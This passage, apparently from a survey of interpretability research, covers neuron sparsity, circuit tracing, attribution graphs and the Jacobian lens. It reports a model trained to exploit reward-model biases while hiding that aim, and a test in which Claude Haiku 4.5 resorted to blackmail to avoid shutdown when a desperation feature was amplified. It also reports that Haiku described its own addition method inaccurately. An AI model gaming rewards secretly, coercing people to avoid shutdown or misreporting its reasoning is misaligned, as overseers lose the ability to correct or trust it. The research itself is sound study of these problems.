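Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

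The first test measured how many neurons matter at any one time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%, a small but not negligible increase. On the made-up loss curve used earlier to compare dictionaries, where the model starts with a loss of 2.0, this would be equivalent to cutting training compute to a third. The paper also describes restoring the model's reasoning by putting back certain "double-negative" activations, which suggests that zeroing these activations harmed reasoning more than the average loss shows.

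The second test measured how many different things each neuron does. Passages about unrelated subjects may activate a neuron for the same reason, so Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

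For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team checked in three ways:

1. A model that had read only the description predicted whether the neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. The team switched off the neuron and put in activations that a model had simulated, token by token, from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
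3. A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

A description that is too broad can easily pass the first check, because "places in the American West" would also distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. The third check can miss descriptions that are too narrow, since one that left out tornadoes could still produce text that activated the neuron very strongly. The simulation is the most informative check because it penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow and measures the effect on the model, though it applies only to strong activations.

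### What a neuron adds

A neuron can also have a simple effect even if the inputs that activate it are unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron activates both on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the word "John". Its automatic description, which covers only when it activates, doesn't mention John.

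In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated the vectors added by neurons into words. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique Anthropic developed for reading the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

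This claim differs from Cammarata's. A neuron's vector is fixed, so the neuron tends to add the same thing whenever its activation has the same sign, and the 1% figure mostly measures how clean those vectors are. The vector alone shows what the neuron contributes but not when. The lens describes a vector by the words it makes more likely, so it could miss effects that no word captures well, such as a change in where a later attention head attends.

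Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had thought that each layer might use its own code, in which case they would have to interpret the layers separately. However, it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

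*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether reading neurons directly is useful. Neurons chosen by their activations and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model by further training. Dictionaries had also done worse than trained classifiers, and unlike neurons, which are already part of the model, they take a lot of computing to train.

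### From 14,000 neurons to 286,000

All the sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary dense models and six mixtures of experts. It kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit.

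Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. All four dense families showed an increase:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
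| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The test becomes somewhat stricter as models improve, because 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller amount. This may explain part of the increase but surely not a factor of twenty.

Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, which is compatible with these numbers. Those neurons had to preserve only the model's preference for one verb form over another, whereas the loss depends on everything the model predicts. Explaining why a model wrote "does" may take a few hundred neurons, while accounting for the whole prediction may take a few hundred thousand.

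inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts chosen by the router, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. If one counts its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. By ranking all of the neurons together, inneratom-ai got this down to 12% for the same loss, so the model is still sparse, just less so than the headline number suggests.

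A second problem is that the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron there receives only a narrow range of inputs and may look selective for that reason. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire used, whose routing depends less on what the token is.

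None of these measurements tests whether neurons are readable. A model could need 286,000 neurons on every token even if each one had a clear label, so the data don't fully support the post's title. They do undermine the hope that larger models will become easier to follow as their neurons become more specialised. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### Weak activations and unusual texts

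The case for readable neurons rests mainly on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues use activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and Cammarata says that about 97% of the neurons in some small samples are free of arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. But we would expect much the same under superposition, since many of the shared neurons in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues also seemed to have a single meaning at high activations. Finding a single meaning at strong activations therefore doesn't distinguish readable neurons from superposition very well.

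The ablation test addresses this worry better than the labels do, since it shows that the model performs almost as well on average without its weak activations. But damage to rare behaviours would hardly change that average. The weak activations may also have most of their effect when many of them add up.

The texts used for testing matter for a similar reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) accepts that at least some of Goodfire's findings should carry over to other models, but points out that people wanted interpretability to anticipate what models would do in unfamiliar situations. A label that works on ordinary web text may fail on the inputs that matter most. The post suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that the model has to learn from the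 prompt. It also proposes a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation of the model's internals should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The results from Transluce and Anthropic's fellows are helpful because they come from outside the company, but they support the narrower claims about circuits and outputs rather than the 90% figure.

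### Readable neurons and an understood model

Some of the best-known critics doubt that the essay changes much, even if its claims about neurons are right. *Media Monitor* relays three responses from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly.

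All three responses came before the November papers, so "hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claim that many neurons have usable labels. Hilton's figure is compatible with that claim because his organisation has a very strict standard for understanding a network. It thinks it more or less understands one with 32 parameters but not one with 432, and a list of good labels would count for little by that standard. Cammarata himself says that his news isn't a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

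The modular addition network of Nanda, Chan and colleagues shows why combinations of neurons could matter a great deal. Of its 512 neurons, 433 follow simple formulas, each with a single frequency. A neuron with frequency 14, for example, repeats its pattern about every eight numbers. Even though this network does only one task, someone could label all 433 neurons correctly in this way and still not know that it adds by rotating points around circles, because the method lies in how the output weights combine the neurons.

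Larger models have far more connections to understand. Going by the numbers for Gemma 3, its largest model has about 1.3 million neurons, and so more than 800 billion pairs in which one neuron could affect another in a later layer. Most of these effects are negligible on any one token, but the important ones change from one text to the next. Even for subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons to reproduce just over 80% of the model's preference.

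Small errors in the labels can also add up. Suppose 10,000 neurons each add 1 to the score of some answer, and the labels misjudge each contribution by 0.5. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the predicted total is off by about 0.5 × √10,000 = 50, or half a percent. If the labels all leave out the same thing, the total is off by 5,000, or 50 percent. Checking neurons one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because each label looks equally good in both. Researchers would have to predict the combined effect of whole groups of neurons and compare it with what the model does.

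Neurons are only one part of a transformer, and attention heads have no neurons to label. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need different methods for the residual stream and attention.

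## Tracing circuits in large language models

Researchers study how a model combines its parts to produce an answer by looking for circuits, which are groups of parts that carry out a task together. They test a proposed circuit by changing its parts and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The first circuits they worked out in language models consisted mainly of attention heads.

### Induction heads

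If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the next word is likely to be "Sally". Transformers can predict this with two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came just before. When the model reaches the second "Aunt", the later head, called an induction head, uses that record to attend to "Sally" and copies it as the prediction.

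Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens, which memorised phrases do not help predict. Language models predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th because they have more context, and the team suspected that induction heads did much more than repeat names and might account for most of this improvement. In dozens of models, the improvement appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as the induction heads formed. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match.

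The team considered its evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, where ablations supported it. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of the model's use of context was only correlational. The rule these heads follow is simple and easy for people to understand, but it is less certain how much of a large model's use of context the rule explains.

### Choosing between two names

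*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a longer circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John went to a store, and the text ended with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

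To find the heads responsible, they used a method called path patching. They ran the model on one of these sentences and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the other run, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the final scores. If the margin fell, the head mattered along that route. Working backwards from the final scores, they found a method with three steps:

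1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred and record where.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

A programmer might well choose the same steps, but some of the details were less predictable. Two of the heads in step 1 are induction heads, which the model uses here to mark a position rather than to copy a word. Two heads near the output lower the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes. When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. So the model may have been using a part even if ablating it changes little.

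### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside it and measured the margin again. If F(M) is the full model's average margin and F(C) is the circuit's, their three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means that K is ablated too.
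- **Minimality:** every head should matter. For each head v, there should be some set K such that ablating v as well as K changes the circuit's margin noticeably.

Completeness is needed because models have redundant parts. Suppose a model has two identical routes, and either one alone gives a margin of 3. A circuit with only one route is faithful. But if researchers ablate that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit's margin falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3.

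The 26 heads kept 87% of the model's margin, and every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%. The circuit also seemed complete when the team ablated random sets of heads or whole groups. But when the team searched for the worst sets, it found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the answer's score, came within 0.1 of the model's margin, closer than the 26 heads did, which shows that a less complete explanation can score higher on faithfulness.

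These scores also depend on how researchers ablate a head. Setting its output to zero may disrupt later layers that rely on its average output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would still have given later heads the information that a name was repeated.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Because the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When they added a sentence about Mary in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although ablating all but the first left the model unable to do the task.

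### Building an attribution graph

Attention heads and whole MLPs are large parts that do different things in different texts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way to trace circuits through smaller units, similar to the entries of a sparse autoencoder. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how those units led to one particular output token:

1. **Train a transcoder.** A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In the version Ameisen and colleagues used, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
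2. **Swap it in.** The transcoder takes the place of all the model's MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers run the original model on the prompt and hold the replacement model's attention patterns fixed at the values they observe. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back as an "error node". The corrected replacement model now gives exactly the original output.
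4. **Calculate the connections.** With attention and the rescaling of activations held fixed, the total input to feature t is a plain sum, hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the weight between them. Each term is one connection in the graph.
5. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers keep the features and connections with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group related features by hand.
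6. **Intervene on the original model.** They suppress or add features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" gets an input of 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.2 from features for state capitals, and 0.8 from error nodes. The graph then accounts for 80% of the feature's input, and nobody knows what the remaining 20% represents.

The evidence that the graph is right comes from step 6, because the error nodes guarantee the exact match in step 3. Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important check.

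### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin", an answer that a model could instead have memorised from similar sentences.

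To test this, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore does use an intermediate step, the same one a person would take. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. Arora and colleagues found a similar result when they traced the same question through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

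### Rhymes chosen in advance

The team also asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, since a language model writes one token at a time.

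These features affected the whole line. When the team suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Making the same kind of change at any other token in the couplet had no effect.

Many human poets also pick a rhyme and write towards it. The result bears on Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody could tell whether a transformer was planning anything, because researchers read a plan from a model's activations and changed it. The plan was very small, and they found planning features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

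### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's method for addition is less familiar. For 36 + 59, one group of features computes an approximate sum, near 92. Another computes the last digit of the sum, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. The input to a feature is a weighted sum, so the contributions from the two numbers simply add:

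f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + b

So f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model first needs features for pairs such as 6 and 9, like entries in a table of memorised sums.

When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, the feature helps predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

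These findings partly reconcile the two earlier accounts of addition in language models. The features resemble the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues described, and the model handles size and last digit separately, which fits the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. A few features, such as one for answers that begin with 95, do not fit the helix.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. The graph shows a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations, and learned to add by a separate process. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that text is a poor record of the thinking behind it. It is much weaker support for his claim about alien contents, because people also estimate sums and memorise small ones, even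 if few combine the two in this way.

### A hidden aim

The same method can expose a motive that a model conceals. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of the systems that score models during training, and to keep this secret. One such bias was a preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the task. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, but in only one case when they gave the model the same 100 questions without the format of a conversation. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the chance of the extra rhyme from 48% to 12%.

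This is close to the kind of inspection that people worried about advanced AI wanted. However, the researchers already knew the model's hidden aim, and its training text had included documents describing the biases. Finding an unknown aim would be harder. A hidden aim may also affect behavior through several routes. For example, the model's habit of recommending chocolate in recipes came mostly from ordinary cooking features, with only a weak contribution from the features about biases.

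### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say even those cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Without error nodes, the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model with prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original half the time, and its average error in rebuilding the MLP outputs was about 11.5%. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, so its replacement model might match the original even less often.

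The gaps also compound. In one example, 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or tokens rather than error nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because error can enter at every step. If two steps are each 80% explained, the chain is only 64% explained. In another example, Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware, but the team could not trace why because nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Attacks on a model's safeguards often use strange text like this.

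Because the method holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that Haiku predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out how the model matched the later "Aunt" with the earlier one, which Olsson and colleagues had already explained in smaller models. When Haiku was given three options for the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows it copying the letter of the right option, but not how it identified that option as right.

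The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invented an answer may therefore require explaining why some feature was off.

Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", because the example texts suggested it. They were able to correct the mistake by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Labels for features involved in refusing requests are harder to check, because nobody can list every possible reason for a refusal.

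### Many circuits for one task

Several circuits may also pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce each network's behaviour, and several interpretations could fit one circuit. More than one algorithm also passed causal tests on the same network. For example, "A or B but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" involve different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

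Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 when it chooses between two names. They looked for small sets of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and GPT-2 chose the right name every time with either set. The sets shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

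Other search methods were unstable too. One produced noticeably different circuits when the team changed only the order in which it processed the heads in each layer, and another produced different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences.

This is strong evidence that a good circuit found by a search may not be the only one, but weaker evidence that the model does the task in many independent ways. When Chen and colleagues removed either set of connections from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though most of the other set remained. Either both sets need the 96 connections they share, and so are not independent, or each set works only when the rest of the model is switched off, which never happens in normal use.

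The team also found a set of three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. They lead from the input through the first MLP to one late head and then to the output. That head appears to be one of two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the score of any name the head attends to, which suggests how the set works. With its other inputs set to zero, the head cannot distinguish between positions, so it attends to all of them equally. It then lowers the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. If so, this circuit only counts names, and the ablation created that method. Adding a second "Mary" would be a good test, because the counts would then be equal, yet the full model still gets about three quarters of such sentences right.

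Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are dispensable. When they banned all three, they could not find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could after separating the sentences in which the right name comes first from those in which it comes second. This separation makes the task much easier, though, because a circuit can just copy the first name if the right name always comes first.

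Circuits also differ less when they are held to a stricter standard. In one comparison, the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Chen and colleagues say that the circuits are meaningful and causally relevant, and object only to calling any one of them *the* mechanism.

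### Rules for inferring a mechanism

Another reply is that the algorithm may be more stable than the components that carry it out. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which circuits kept broadly the same algorithm across training and model size while their components changed. If that holds generally, researchers should expect to agree on the steps of a computation rather than on its exact connections. However, the toy networks of Méloux and colleagues suggest that even the steps may not be unique.

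Hu and colleagues argue that the field needs explicit rules for inferring mechanisms from experiments. Finding that a part of the network affects the output, for example, does not show what that part does. Results from patching can also depend on the comparison input and the measure of success.

When researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model may partly compensate, and by different amounts on different inputs, so the result may not isolate what the head does. Research on zebra finches has run into a similar problem. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden disruption comes partly from the effect on other regions, so it does not isolate what the silenced region does.

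They propose stating what operation a part is supposed to perform, then deriving predictions that rival accounts would not make, including predictions about what should stay the same. By this standard, replacing Texas with California and getting Sacramento is better evidence than a high faithfulness score. Passing the test does not establish that an account is complete, but an account is unlikely to pass by chance.

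### Circuits since 2025

Other groups can now trace circuits. Anthropic released open-source tools for making attribution graphs, and researchers have used them on small open models from Google and Meta. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have replicated and extended the method. Some researchers have avoided transcoders by building circuits from neurons or by training models with very few connections.

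Researchers have also made some progress on attention. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku explained why certain heads attend where they do, but only for one narrow behaviour and after much manual work.

A more general improvement helps explain what features do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and seem to promote the same words. Suppressing one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other did not affect that answer, but it changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the code that computers use for green. The difference was visible in the later features that each one feeds into.

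The team then tested whether these connections help in general. They collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each. Only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. A perfect score was 0, and guessing averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and 0.355 with the later connections and the words each feature promotes.

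The researchers also applied the idea to a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refuses to do. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on that desperation. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail. None of the others had this effect, although their standard descriptions looked much the same.

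## Translating internal states into words

Circuit tracing breaks a model's activations into parts and labels each one, while other methods turn a whole activation directly into text. The simplest is the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. It rescales the residual stream, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This often works in late layers but tends to give gibberish in earlier ones, where the model stores information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens useful but "often brittle". Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output.

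An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, gives fuller answers, but it can learn only from activations whose contents researchers already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its answer, so an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian could guess "yes" without using the activation.

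### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of neurons, needs no labelled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by measuring how activations affect what a model writes later.

Let h be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. If researchers add a small vector δ to h, the final layer's stream at the same position or a later one, t′, changes by approximately

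(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The part in brackets is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final stream responds to each coordinate of h. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the change in every token's score.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what an activation represents with what that prompt happens to need. Suppose that strengthening some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 on most prompts, and raises the score of "eight" by 1 on one prompt about legs. On that prompt, the direction would seem to mean "eight". Over 1,000 prompts, the average effect on "eight" is only 0.001, while the effect on "spider" stays near 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, and over all pairs of positions with t′ at or after t:

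J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

To read an activation, they apply this average in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

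Each token w also has its own direction, v_w, the row for w in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Apart from the rescaling, the lens's score for w is v_w·h. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds that, on average across contexts, a small push along v_w raises the token's score faster than an equal push in any other direction.

The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. When the model processes an unfinished sentence about the animal that spins webs, the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first for the next three layers.

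The tuned lens predicts the next token much better than the Jacobian lens, but that makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from about two fifths of the way through the model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, offers a plausible explanation. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it learns everything that tends to follow from a state, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation.

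### Swapping one word for another

A list containing "spider" doesn't show that the model uses the concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two words and left the rest of the activation alone. If V is the matrix whose two columns are the words' directions, the strengths are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V (needed because the directions overlap). The new activation is

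h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two numbers in c. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8 when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

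The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animal also swaps the answer. If so, swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should start to work at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate step (here, the animal) took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number.

The team also tested whether the concept has other representations that matter as much. Without using the lens, it found a direction for each intermediate step by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same thing. It then split each direction into a combination of 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%, and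 in only 6% when the team prevented the swap from altering the word directions. Similarly, in an earlier result about which concepts the model reports, a small component had most of the effect.

Some swaps carry over to several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model named. But across 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the model ranked the expected answer first in only 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words worked least often. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other form, or its concept of a number may not match the token for it.

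### What the model does without the words

Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the activations that are sums of a few word directions, usually at most 25. Much of what a language model does appears not to depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction in its activations with the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

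A test of character counting gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use a fact without representing it in the form the lens reads.

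In a broader test, the team removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a band of layers. They left in any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disturb its reasoning more than its immediate output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were nearly unaffected. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

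Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) overstates this test by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. The experiment removed ten word directions, but about 25 are typically active at once in the middle layers.

Those 25 directions explain at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what an equal number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this figure is a share of variance, not of the model's dimensions or information. The dictionary entries outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping, so at least some of the remaining variance is probably intelligible, though not as single words.

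### A comparison with the brain

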